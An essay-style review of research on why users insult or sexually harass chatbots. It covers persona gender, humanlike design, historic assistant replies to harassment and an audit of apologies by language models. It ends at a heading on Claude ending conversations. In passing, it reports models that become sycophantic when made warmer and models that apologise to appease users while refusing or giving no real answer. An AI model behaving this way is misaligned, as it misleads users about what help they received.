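These figures fit the theory that people apply their social habits to computers, since the gender gap was almost the same with AI as with humans. According to the published summary, participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in the results section, defection out of distrust was most frequent against male-labelled humans.

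Men accounted for most of the difference in cooperation between human and AI partners. They cooperated with 47.9% of humans and 42.7% of AI partners, a drop Bazazi and colleagues attribute to men exploiting AI more. Women cooperated with humans and AI about equally (52.9% and 51.9%). But both men and women cooperated more with AI partners labeled female than with those labeled male.

Exploiting a partner in a game is different from verbally abusing a chatbot. A player earns more points by exploiting a partner and could do so without any contempt, whereas someone who insults a chatbot gains nothing except perhaps amusement or relief. Researchers also can't use the game to separate sexual harassment from general insults, because players exchange no words.

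The results may not apply outside Britain either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) found that Americans cooperated with 49% of humans but only 36% of AI partners in the same kind of game, while people in Japan treated both nearly alike. The study compared human and AI partners, so the gender gap could vary more or less than this across countries.

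Race and age might affect hostility too, but the evidence on them is thinner. De Angeli cites research in which a virtual character's ethnicity and attractiveness influenced how people responded to it, but this is not a measure of abuse. Bazazi and colleagues did not vary race, but they suggest that people may discriminate against machines by country of origin and that voice assistants' accents are therefore worth studying.

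### What a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign users to a chatbot named "Emma" or "Max" and count sexual comments and insults separately. In one pair of conditions, the name would appear only on the chat window. In the other, the name would also be in the system prompt. Comparing the two pairs would show how much the model's own behaviour adds. Even in the first pair, only users' first messages would isolate the effect of the name, because Emma's users might write differently from the start and so receive different replies.

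The test would need many participants because abuse is rare. If the shares of conversations with a sexual comment are p₁ for Max and p₂ for Emma, the number of conversations needed for each persona is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 1% of Max's conversations and 2% of Emma's contain a sexual comment, each persona needs about 2,300 conversations, each from a different user, to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Emma's rate is 1.5%, each persona needs about 7,700. Mahmood and Huang's study, with 40 participants, could not have detected a difference like this, but a company with a popular chatbot could gather enough data quickly.

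### Choosing a persona's gender

Companies have to choose a persona without waiting for that experiment. Brennan and Cheong describe an AI agent that helps run live and hybrid events. Its designers had given it a male presentation and synthetic voice, and a faculty member later asked whether they could also offer a female voice.

A female persona has practical advantages. People playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more with AI partners labelled female than with any other AI partners, and Mahmood and Huang's participants rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5). The main objection is that a female persona will probably receive more sexual comments. Critics also say that a female assistant who takes orders reinforces a stereotype of women as servants. According to the New Statesman, UNESCO advised in 2019 that assistants should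 no longer be "female by default".

A male persona will probably receive fewer sexual comments, but people may trust it less, since participants in the game expected only 40% of male-labelled partners to cooperate. Brennan and Cheong also point out that a male default is itself a gendered choice. An agent that leads discussions in a man's voice may avoid the stereotype of the female servant, but it fits the stereotype that men should be in charge.

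Evidence is mixed on whether a neutral persona avoids both problems. The androgynous character in the maths game received less abuse than the female one, but in the game where participants could exploit their partners, they exploited those with no gender about as often as those labelled female (19% and 20%). Users may also assign a gender themselves. Bazazi and colleagues cite a study in which people usually took ChatGPT to be male, but tended to see it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. Pinelli and colleagues also found that perceived gender depended on the situation. Most users might therefore still think of a chatbot that comforts people as a woman, even if the company removed every gender marker.

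Letting users choose a chatbot's voice would respect their preferences, but Brennan and Cheong object when only the voice differs. If two agents behave identically, the user can only choose which gender they would rather hear in that role. Choice could also concentrate abuse, because users who want to harass a female chatbot would pick the female voice. Its logs would then contain more sexual comments even if the voice had not changed anyone's behaviour.

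Brennan and Cheong proposed giving any second agent a distinct personality, so that users have something other than gender to choose by. They acknowledge the risk that designers will make the female character warmer and more deferential, which would build the stereotype into her behaviour. Such a character may also be less reliable, since other researchers have found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

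For an operator mainly worried about sexual harassment, a neutral persona is the cautious choice, although the evidence that it helps comes mostly from one maths game. Whichever persona the operator chooses, it can test whether the persona's gender changes the model's replies. Brennan and Cheong suggest changing only the gender cue in the character's description and giving both versions the same 15 prompts, which cover situations such as emotional support and ethical judgement. They would then score the replies on five scales, one of which runs from collaborative to authoritative. If "Emma" is more accommodating than "Max", the operator can correct this before release.

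## Does a more humanlike chatbot receive more hostility or less?

People might treat a humanlike chatbot better than a plain one because most people dislike hurting anything that seems to think and feel, and some of that reluctance may extend to software with a name and a friendly manner. But people might also expect more of such a chatbot and become more hostile when it fails. A user who chats with "Emma" may assume that it follows a conversation as a person would, and so get angrier than they would at a search box when it misunderstands a simple request for the third time.

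The first prediction requires users to believe that a humanlike chatbot has something like a mind, and the second requires them to believe that it is more capable. Humanlike design may produce neither belief. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied how humanlike a chatbot's design features were and how sociable its conversation was, in an experiment with about 2,400 people. Users rated the version high on both 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the version low on both, but they didn't rate it as detectably more intelligent, competent or conscious. If this is typical, humanlike features change how humanlike a chatbot seems more than they change what people believe about its mind or abilities, and either effect on hostility could be small.

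### Sparing what seems to have a mind

Most of the evidence that people treat humanlike machines better comes from studies of robots. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites earlier work in which people felt more empathy towards robots with more humanlike features, and were less willing to switch off a robot that acted intelligently and agreeably. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) describes an online experiment in which people who thought a virtual robot was less able to think and feel made more rude comments to it.

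The causation behind that correlation could run the other way. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, point out that people who are about to hurt someone tend to see their victim as slightly less capable of thinking and feeling, which lets them keep thinking well of themselves. Someone who enjoys insulting a robot may therefore decide afterwards that it has no feelings to hurt.

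Keijsers and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people what to believe. In their second experiment, 67 participants spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized toy robot. Some had first read that Vector had his own personality and got upset when people mistreated him, while others had read that it was only programmed to look that way. Participants then chose one of four reviews for the laboratory to display next to the robot at its open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending. One praised Vector for knowing that "he's just a silly little robot".

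Participants who had read that Vector had a mind condemned its mistreatment more strongly than the others did (3.98 versus 3.57 on a five-point scale), but they were about as likely to pick a condescending review (p = 0.262). The participants who condemned mistreatment most strongly were the most likely to pick such a review.

Choosing a condescending review is a mild form of abuse, and perhaps a poor measure of it. The other condescending review called Vector "adorable" and "really cute", so some participants may have chosen that review because they had grown fond of the robot. With 67 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives a reason not to infer how much people abuse robots from how much they disapprove of the abuse. In *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), people who watched videos of the same abuse directed at a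 robot and at a human judged the two about equally wrong, yet people do things to robots that they would rarely do to each other.

Perceiving a mind in a machine is sometimes associated with treating it more harshly. In another experiment, 217 people taught a small humanoid robot to recognise emotions in faces and could punish its mistakes by cutting its energy supply. Among participants who had to follow instructions about the right answers, those who attributed more mind to the robot punished it less. But if they had first watched a 20-second warning about the dangers of robots and AI, those who attributed more mind to it punished it more. The reason for this reversal is unclear, because the researchers measured perceived mind but did not manipulate it, and the warning did not measurably increase how threatened people felt. People already thinking about a robot takeover may find a robot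 that can think more alarming.

### Cleverbot

The main evidence from chatbot logs supports the opposite prediction. Cleverbot, the successor to Jabberwacky, also learns its lines from what people type. Researchers analysed 283 of its conversations and found that users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when it behaved more like a human.

The researchers did not manipulate any variables, and they warned against concluding that the humanlike behaviour caused the abuse. The abuse could have caused the humanlike behaviour. If a user insults Cleverbot and it answers with a retort that an earlier user typed, the exchange looks like two people arguing. Long conversations could also contain more abuse and more humanlike behaviour.

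If the effect is real, frustration is only one possible cause. Keijsers and colleagues argue that bullying requires a target that the bully thinks can feel humiliated, so seeming to have a mind, which might protect a chatbot, also makes it worth insulting. De Angeli and Carpenter suggested that users insult a program to set themselves apart from it. If so, they might feel more need to do this as the program becomes more like them. Sexual comments have a simpler explanation, which is that flirting with a program is more fun if it answers sensibly.

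### When the chatbot makes mistakes

Brendel and colleagues compared a humanlike chatbot with a neutral one in two online experiments. According to TU Dresden's *Stupid computer!* (2024), the humanlike chatbot had a name, a gender and a picture, answered in a very friendly way and added emojis. The neutral chatbot had none of these features. The team expected people to be less aggressive towards the humanlike one.

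In the first experiment, with 175 participants, both chatbots worked without errors, and the humanlike design led to no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 participants, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, and users attacked the humanlike chatbot too, contrary to what the team had expected. Brendel and colleagues found three pathways from perceived humanness to aggression:

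- More humanlike → more frustration at errors → more aggression
- More humanlike → more satisfaction with the service → less frustration → less aggression
- More humanlike → fewer highly offensive words from users who do get frustrated

The net effect on frustration depends on the size of the first two pathways. Suppose that one extra point of perceived humanness directly adds *a* points of frustration. It also adds *b* points of satisfaction, and each point of satisfaction removes *c* points of frustration. Then

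change in frustration = a − b × c

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies could add the same name and face to their chatbots and get opposite results. Suppose the humanlike design directly raises frustration by 0.3, but also raises users' liking of the chatbot's friendly manner by 0.5, and each point of liking lowers frustration by 0.4. Overall, frustration rises slightly, by 0.1 (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4). If the design raises liking by 0.9 instead, frustration falls slightly, by 0.06.

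The third pathway affects what people say rather than how many of them become aggressive, so the frequency and severity of abuse can move in opposite directions. Another invented example shows how:

| Out of 1,000 users who meet errors | Neutral chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Become aggressive | 100 | 120 |
| Use highly offensive words | 40 | 24 |
| Are aggressive in milder words | 60 | 96 |

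Companies could count accurately and still disagree about whether the humanlike design increased hostility. One that counts aggressive users would conclude that it raised hostility by 20%, while one whose filter detects only the worst words would conclude that it reduced hostility by 40%.

The pathways are less certain than the comparison between the two designs, because Brendel and colleagues controlled which chatbot each person used but not how humanlike that person found it. Being happy with the service may have led users to rate the chatbot as more humanlike. The finding about offensive words may also rest on very few people. TU Dresden reports that about 10% of users were aggressive, which would be about 20 of the 201 participants in the second experiment.

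In *F*** You!*, Riquel, Brendel and colleagues (2021) had already called humanlike design a "double-edged sword" because it reduced dissatisfaction but directly increased frustration. Their experiment also had 201 participants and two conditions, and involved most of the same researchers, so the paper is probably an earlier report of the same data, not a replication.

### Manner and mood

A name and a face may matter less than how the chatbot behaves when something goes wrong. In *You are an Idiot!* (Brendel, Greve and colleagues, 2020), 169 people, nearly all in Germany, tried to book a tyre change with a chatbot called Gerd Müller. The chatbot first offered them 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When they declined and proposed another time, it rejected that before offering a reasonable one. Every participant saw the same name and the same photo of a man, but the chatbot's manner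 was either helpful, apologetic or blaming. The blaming version told users that they had been "unable to accept" its first offer.

| Manner | Perceived humanness (1–8) | Frustration (1–8) | Users who were abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.96 | 3.81 | 0% |
| Apologetic | 4.26 | 3.72 | 17% |
| Blaming | 2.79 | 4.15 | 38% |

Users' frustration varied only slightly with how the chatbot spoke to them, and those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.398). The differences in abuse were far too large for that, so frustration can't be the whole explanation. Perceived humanness doesn't predict the ranking for abuse either, since users rated the helpful and apologetic versions about equally humanlike, but only the apologetic one received any abuse.

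The abuse figures are probably high because they include sarcasm, irony and words typed in capitals, which one of the researchers identified. A chatbot that blames its users for its own absurd offer is likely to get sarcastic answers.

"Perceived humanness" is also a questionable label. The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot seemed competent, polite, appealing and well thought out, and whether it responded well. A rude person would score badly on most of these even though they are human. If Brendel and colleagues used a similar scale in 2023, the pathway from humanness to satisfaction may mostly show that people are satisfied with chatbots they like.

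The effect also depends on whether the user arrives angry. *Blame the Bot*, by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, combined data from a telecommunications company with four experiments and found that customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot was humanlike. *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), an account by a member of the same team, reports that the company data contained more than 1.5 million text entries, and that humanising the chatbot improved satisfaction for everyone except angry customers. The American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom* attributes this to expectations, since angry people feel most strongly that they need a good outcome, and anger makes them quicker to blame and punish whoever falls short.

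Crolic and colleagues measured customers' satisfaction and opinions of the company rather than hostility, and an unhappy customer doesn't necessarily swear at the chatbot. But their results support the idea that people hold a humanlike chatbot to a higher standard. They also suggest that a smiling face is a worse choice for a chatbot that handles complaints than for one that gives opening hours.

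### Who becomes aggressive

In the 2023 experiments, frustrated users were more likely to become aggressive if they were impulsive. Riquel and colleagues found that highly impulsive users tended to insult the chatbot severely when it made an error. A design that reduces average frustration may therefore do little about the worst messages if these come mainly from a few impulsive people who still get frustrated.

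Strait and colleagues found that Twitter users who abused robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. The researchers suggest that a system could predict abuse from a record of how each person usually talks, or look for signs that someone is upset and try to calm them down. Which approach would work better depends on whether the hostility comes from a lasting trait or a passing mood.

Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, surveyed 645 people about their ethical outlook and the language they used with chatbots. Idealism, roughly the belief that doing the right thing never has to harm anyone, helped explain who used profanity and offensive words.

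Perceived humanlikeness also mattered. People who found chatbots more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words about acquaintances they disliked, ethnic groups and political parties. This fits neither prediction, because the hostility is aimed at others rather than the chatbot. It is closer to what people say to a friend in private. But a word filter would count it as abuse in the chatbot's logs, which could make a humanlike chatbot appear to receive more hostility than it does.

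### A warmer persona on a language model

The chatbots in the studies of errors followed fairly narrow scripts, but a language model can sustain a persona through any conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such personas on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. In December 2025 they randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas for 18 days. The "relational" persona was warmer, more empathetic and more engaging, while the other was concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both ran on the same model and differed only in the system prompt.

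Users with the relational persona exchanged 24.2% more messages with the chatbot, started 8.1% more sessions and had it create 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. In the first session, the persona increased exchanges by about 16% among users who opened by socialising or asking for information, but made no detectable difference among those who opened with a concrete task. It also increased the number of later sessions by 49.4% among users who had come to socialise.

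Li and colleagues did not measure hostility, but their results show how a warm persona could change the amount of hostility in a log without making anyone ruder. If the share of hostile messages stayed the same, 24% more messages would mean 24% more hostile ones. The share could also rise, because swearing and insults tend to build up during a session, and longer conversations allow more time for that. The persona also brought back people who wanted to socialise, a category that included companionship and role-play, where sexual comments are probably more common than in requests for slides.

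The experiment is a good model for measuring hostility because users wrote their opening message before they had seen how the persona behaved. Any difference in abuse after that point would be due to the chatbot's replies. But even this experiment may have been too small. Its users averaged 10.8 exchanges each, or about 103,000 in total. The word patterns in Zeng and colleagues' audit imply roughly one insult or threat per 2,700 messages. At that rate, the transcripts would contain about 38, so only a large difference between the personas would be detectable.

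### Can both predictions be right?

Many of these results are compatible once chatbot errors and customer anger are taken into account. When the chatbot worked, the humanlike design caused no extra aggression in Brendel and colleagues' first experiment, and customers who weren't angry slightly preferred it in the studies by Crolic and colleagues. The disadvantages appeared when the chatbot failed or the customer was already angry. People may well be gentler with a humanlike chatbot in general but more annoyed when it fails, and the milder language in Brendel and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they stay somewhat gentler even when annoyed.

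This account doesn't explain the sexual comments to Cleverbot, since users don't usually proposition a chatbot for making a mistake. Sexual harassment may differ from insults and increase as a chatbot becomes better company, whether or not it makes mistakes. The account also doesn't explain why telling people that a robot had a mind changed what they condemned without detectably changing what they did.

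It is also unclear how far the findings about errors apply to current language models, which seldom make mistakes like offering a tyre change at eleven on a Sunday night. They are more likely to annoy users by refusing a request or by being confidently wrong. A refusal from a warm, humanlike persona might feel like a personal rejection, or the warmth might soften it. An operator could find out by randomly assigning a humanlike or a less humanlike persona to users whose requests the model refuses, and counting mild and severe abuse separately. For now, Brendel advises developers to be cautious about humanlike design and to consider how each added element, such as a name, a gender or an age, might help or harm.

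## Which replies to abuse work?

### What assistants used to say

In the late 2010s, voice assistants seldom told a user who harassed them to stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo* (2018), tested this with 35 sexual prompts based on messages customers had sent to their university's chatbot. The prompts included questions about gender ("What is your gender?"), sexual comments ("I love watching porn"), insults and demands for sex. The researchers sent them to Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Cortana, to four chatbots with handwritten rules, including ELIZA, and to four trained on example conversations, including Cleverbot. For comparison, they also tested six adult chatbots designed to encourage sexual talk.

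Of the 689 replies, 40.5% were nonsense or non-answers, such as silence, web search results and "I don't know". Another 26.1% refused, avoided the question, told the user off or returned the insult. The remaining third answered the question, joked or flirted. Flirting made up 22% of all replies, mostly from the adult chatbots. Polite refusals made up only 5.9%.

The commercial assistants tended to answer questions about gender but avoid harsher prompts, usually by not understanding them or by offering search results. Siri was an exception and most often told users off for insults. But the "telling off" category included the reply "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings", which a user could easily take as flirting. A test by the news site Quartz had similar results a year earlier. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa to See Who Would Stand* (2017) reports that the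 assistants mostly evaded harassment, sometimes thanked the user or flirted, and rarely objected.

A chatbot can also seem to flirt without using any suggestive words. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own model on 20,000 Reddit exchanges, after filtering out profanity. When they asked it about the size of its breasts, it replied "How about you ask me?" The reply is harmless by itself but becomes an invitation after that question. Filtering out profanity therefore didn't solve the problem, because the model still had to recognise harassment to avoid encouraging it.

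In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made these replies widely known with a report called *I'd Blush if I Could*, after Siri's old answer to a user who called it a bitch. Siri also answered "Who's your daddy?" with "You are", according to KTVU's *UN report highlights gender bias in AI personal assistants*. UNESCO objected that a female assistant "honours commands and responds to queries regardless of their tone or hostility" (quoted in PinkNews' *Siri and Alexa reinforce gender biases, says UN*, 2019). UNESCO said this reinforces the belief that women are subservient and put up with poor treatment.

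Cercas Curry and Rieser similarly worried that people might carry over habits formed with machines to how they treat other people, though they wrote that the well-being of the systems was not in question. Both arguments depend on habits carrying over in this way. Siri's replies show that the scripts were submissive, but not that anyone treated a woman worse after hearing them.

### How companies changed their scripts

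Companies began editing the scripts before UNESCO published its report. VentureBeat's *Petition asks Siri and Alexa to flip the script on sexual harassment* describes a campaign on the website Care2 that asked Apple and Amazon for more assertive replies. KTVU reported that the assistants lost some of their most flirtatious and apologetic lines after online petitions in late 2017.

The new replies were mostly neutral. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, reports that Siri began answering "you're a bitch" with "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa with "I'm not sure what outcome you expect". The project criticises both for deflecting the insult to avoid offending customers, instead of saying "no" or calling the language inappropriate.

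The Brazilian bank Bradesco went further with BIA, a female-presenting assistant launched in 2016. *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?* (Beatrys and Peruzzo, 2025) reports that, according to the bank, BIA received about 95,000 offensive and sexually harassing messages in 2020. These were a small share of BIA's traffic, which the paper puts at more than 800 million interactions since 2016, or roughly 160 million a year. If 2020 was an average year, about one interaction in 1,700 was abusive. The true rate was probably lower, since BIA opened to customers only in 2017 and its use presumably grew. An "interaction" may also be different from a message. Even so, the estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the one insult or threat per 2,700 messages in the audit by Zeng and colleagues.

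BIA used to answer some of this abuse with "I didn't understand, could you repeat it?", according to Ads of the World's *New BIA Responses Against Harassment* (2021). From April 2021, its replies included "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else" and "For you, it can be a joke. For me, it was violent." Sanche (2024), in *Comunicação e ações de combate à violência a mulher*, analysed the bank's campaign website, which displayed the old and new replies, and found that the new ones also gave legal information and statistics that varied with the offence. She also noted that the bank blamed only its customers for the harassment, although its own script had made BIA docile.

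Bradesco changed its call centres as well as its chatbot, BIA. Ferreira (2022), in *Harassment and Offenses to Conversational Agents*, interviewed three Bradesco employees and reports that the bank spent all of 2020 on the project. The bank reasoned that people were probably harassing its telephone staff too, and it found many calls with explicit sexual harassment. It then rewrote the call-centre scripts and retrained the staff. This may have mattered more than BIA's replies, because telephone workers at various companies told a Brazilian journalist that they could neither report such callers nor hang up.

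The public reaction to the campaign was largely hostile. By June 2021 its main video had 168 million views on YouTube and over 44,000 dislikes. Beatrys and Peruzzo read the 500 most-liked comments and found many that mocked the bank for political correctness or accused it of hypocrisy, for example because it pestered pensioners with loan offers. Others repeated that BIA was only a robot, and some used this to justify harassing it. The line "For me, it was violent" is open to that objection because it presents BIA as a victim, whereas "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else" sets a rule that holds whether or not BIA has feelings.

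The comments show how people reacted to an advertisement, not how customers behaved when BIA rebuked them. The campaign's other figures, such as 1.5 million visits to its website, measure attention. Ferreira also reports that interactions with BIA rose steeply afterwards, which makes a simple count of abusive messages misleading. Some people probably came to see the new replies, and the quickest way to see them was to harass BIA. To find out whether the new replies reduced harassment, the bank would have needed to keep the old ones for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves.

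### Which replies people approve of

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) compared replies to abuse, extending their earlier audit to 109 prompts and 2,441 replies. They had 472 crowd workers rate how appropriate the replies would be in a workplace. They excluded ungrammatical or incoherent replies and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

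| Type of reply | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
| Silence | (none) | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime" (after "Talk dirty to me") | 0.429 |
| Not knowing | "I don't understand." | 0.429 |
| Telling off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.414 |
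| Flirting | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | "Go away", followed by a slur | 0.341 |

Polite refusal ranked highest among men, women and every age group, but its lead was modest. It scored 0.057 higher than telling the user off, about a third of a standard deviation, so many raters must have preferred a telling-off to some of the refusals.

Flirting scored low partly because of how the study filtered its raters. To remove careless raters, Cercas Curry and Rieser excluded anyone who gave high scores to the adult chatbots' replies more than 55% of the time. Since those chatbots mostly flirted, this also excluded people who sincerely liked flirtatious replies. The filter is less likely to explain why polite refusal scored higher than silence or jokes.

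The best reply also depended on the prompt. After sexual demands, an evasive answer such as "I'm still figuring that out" scored slightly higher than a polite refusal (0.483 against 0.465). Telling the user off scored 0.453 after sexual insults but 0.404 after questions about gender, which many people wouldn't consider harassment. Ratings differed most by age for jokes, which scored 0.308 among raters aged 45 and over and between 0.43 and 0.45 among younger groups.

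People liked polite refusals best, but commercial assistants seldom used them. Cortana refused politely in 17% of cases and Alexa in 2%. Alley, a simple chatbot for language learners, did so in 31% of cases and had the highest average score of any system.

None of the replies in that study openly named sexual harassment the way BIA's new script did. De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2024), in *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?*, wrote some that did. They asked 11 women and 11 men to choose between real replies from four commercial assistants and new ones, some assertive and some angry. A new reply won the most votes for three of the four assistants. For Alexa, the winner was its real answer to "What is your gender?", perhaps because the evaluators didn't see the question as harassment.

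Women and men often chose different replies. In response to "Can you take off your clothes?", women tended to prefer "Your behavior is entirely unacceptable; what you are doing is called sexual harassment," while men tended to prefer "I'm digital." For each reply, between 73% and 100% of each group preferred an assertive tone of voice to an angry or neutral one. Each group had only 11 people, so a single vote changes these figures by nine percentage points.

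A reply that raters approve of may not reduce abuse. The raters in these studies were bystanders, and someone who harasses a chatbot for fun may want the reaction that a bystander finds appropriate. A firm rebuke could stop or amuse them, while silence could bore them or leave them free to try again. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge this and write that the ultimate test should come from people actually using the system.

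The behavioural research cited in the 2018 audit is inconsistent. One study found that telling pupils off did not reduce their abuse of characters in teaching software, while another found that rebukes did reduce hate speech on Twitter. This is possibly because other people can see a rebuke on Twitter, while a pupil alone with a cartoon tutor has no reputation to protect. If so, the Twitter result may not apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

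Approval can still be a reasonable goal. A parent whose child hears someone insult the family's smart speaker may care more about the example the reply sets than about its effect on the rude person. But a company that wants fewer abusive messages has to count those messages rather than rely on approval.

### Guilt, shame and anger

Hyojin Chin and Mun Yong Yi came closer to measuring how a reply affects an abusive user. In experiments published in 2019 and, with a colleague, in 2020, they had each participant insult, threaten or swear at three chatbots, by text in one experiment and by voice in another. One chatbot avoided the abuse, one answered with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported how guilty, ashamed and angry they felt, because earlier research had linked these emotions to whether people go on being aggressive.

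According to Ferreira's summary of the 2020 results, participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic chatbot than with the other two. They also rated it the most capable. Opinions of the counterattacking chatbot were mixed. The type of abuse affected how ashamed participants felt only in the voice experiment, perhaps because saying a threat aloud is harder than typing it.

Chin and Yi's participants considered the avoiding chatbot the most inappropriate and least competent of the three, whereas the crowd workers had ranked silence second. The two results may be compatible, because someone reading a transcript can take silence after a sexual remark as dignified, while someone talking to the assistant may conclude that it hasn't understood. The crowd workers also judged replies to sexual prompts, whereas Chin and Yi studied insults, threats and swearing.

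The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers told people to be abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser object that the participants were therefore not genuine abusers, and they cite another team whose pilot with a similar set-up produced unnatural conversations. Participants who insult a chatbot on instruction may feel guilty because they wouldn't normally do it, while people who do it by choice may not.

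Even if the guilt was real, the questionnaires didn't measure whether it changed what people did next. Keijsers and colleagues argued that a bully needs a target that seems able to feel humiliated. If they are right, an empathetic reply that mentions the chatbot's hurt feelings could shame an ordinary user into stopping but reward a bully. An empathetic reply that addresses the user's frustration ("That's the third time I've got this wrong, and I can see why you're annoyed") would avoid this risk, because it doesn't claim that the chatbot is suffering.

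### Do apologies make users angrier?

Apologising is a common reply to an annoyed user, but an audit of 2023 conversations by Zeng and colleagues suggests that it often doesn't calm people down. The audit covered 721,020 pairs of a model's reply and the user's next message. Word patterns flagged the next message as hostile after 3.16% of the 59,300 replies that contained an apology and 1.66% of the others.

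They expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

After an apology: 0.0316 / 0.9684 ≈ 0.0326

After other replies: 0.0166 / 0.9834 ≈ 0.0169

Odds ratio: 0.0326 / 0.0169 ≈ 1.9

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Other factors explain some of the gap. For example, many apologies accompany refusals, and refusals also precede hostility. The ratio fell to 1.56 after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for refusals, hedging, reply length, conversation length, and how far the conversation had gone.

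Most flags from the word patterns were false alarms, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The adjusted ratio was 1.69 when Zeng and colleagues dropped the three least reliable categories, including profanity, and 2.19 when they used the separate harassment labels from OpenAI's classifier. Of the 23 models they could test, 20 had a ratio above 1.

A comparison between models gives the opposite result. Models that apologised more often received less harassment after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. An invented example shows how both findings can be true:

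| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain an apology | 20% | 5% |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Hostile messages after all replies | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Within each model, hostility is twice as likely after an apology. But Model A apologises four times as often as the other model and receives less than a third as much hostility. The pattern reverses between models because they differ in something other than apologies, which makes hostility rarer for Model A throughout. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row might conclude that apologies calm users.

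Zeng and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' training. In their view, careful training makes a model more polite, so it apologises more, and more useful, so it annoys people less. They also suggest that such models attract calmer users, but their data give this idea little support. Calmer users should send less harassment in their first messages, yet a model's apology rate had almost no correlation with harassment in those messages (0.05). With only 24 models, though, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

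The finding within conversations doesn't prove that apologies cause hostility either. Models apologise when something has gone wrong, and users get angry for the same reason. Suppose a model writes faulty code, the user complains, and the model apologises but supplies code with the same fault. The user then swears at the model because the code is still faulty, even though the swearing comes right after an apology.

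Zeng and colleagues tried to rule out some explanations of this kind. The association remained when they excluded refusals (1.62) and conversations containing a jailbreak (1.52). It weakened to 1.25 when they controlled for hostility in the user's previous message, so part of it reflects users who were angry before the apology. None of these checks excludes the faulty-code case, where the model refuses nothing and the user has only been mildly annoyed so far.

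In a sample of 53 genuine apologies, 30 were deflections, in which the model apologised but then refused or gave no real answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that preference training may teach models to apologise to appease users, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. They advise developers to treat such an apology as a sign that the answer needs improving.

The tyre-booking experiment by Brendel and colleagues supports this advice. Users abused the apologetic version more often than the helpful one, although the experiment tested only one scripted chatbot.

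A similar experiment with a language model would be simple to run. Whenever a user reported an error, the operator could randomly choose whether the model apologised, corrected the error or did both, then check the user's next message for hostility. If apologies caused the whole raw difference between 3.16% and 1.66%, about 1,600 conversations per version would be enough to detect it, by the formula given earlier for comparing "Emma" and "Max". If the true odds ratio were 1.25, each version would need about 17,000.

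### Does the persona change the reply?

In the 2018 audit by Cercas Curry and Rieser, the adult chatbots insulted users more than any other kind of system. Most of those insults came from the male characters, and many were homophobic, apparently because the scripts assumed the user was a man. The audit included only six adult chatbots, so this pattern may reflect the taste of a few writers more than a general difference between male and female personas. But it shows that people who write a character also decide how it responds to abuse.

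The persona can also change how people interpret the same words. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite Sheryl Brahnam's argument that several common replies fit a stereotype when the chatbot is female. It plays the victim if it gives in, the "bitch" if it insults the user back, and innocent if it doesn't understand. "I don't understand" might seem coy from Emma but only like a software fault from Max. De Grazia and colleagues used only female voices in their experiment and propose repeating it with male and neutral ones.

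Scripted assistants such as the old Siri had a limited stock of replies, so a company could read them all and delete the bad ones. A language model writes each reply afresh, and its replies to abuse could vary with the persona without anyone intending it. An operator can check for this by adding hostile messages to the paired test that Brennan and Cheong suggest. The operator should send each message to both versions of the persona many times, because the model may answer differently each time. The operator can then sort the replies into the categories from the 2018 audit and compare how often each version refuses, jokes or apologises.

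The test messages should include both sexual harassment and insults from users who have a real problem, since a good reply to one may be a poor reply to the other. "I won't answer that" is a sensible response to "Emma, what are you wearing?" but not to "You idiot, you've booked the wrong flight again", because the second user still needs the right flight.

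## Should a model set limits or leave an abusive conversation?

A user can always send another insult, however well a chatbot words its reply, unless the model closes the conversation. Some versions of Claude have been able to do this since August 2025. Anthropic later added a rule against cruelty to its models, effective 12 November 2026. People disagree about whether these measures protect the model, the user or somebody else, and the evidence for each differs.

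### How Claude ends a conversation

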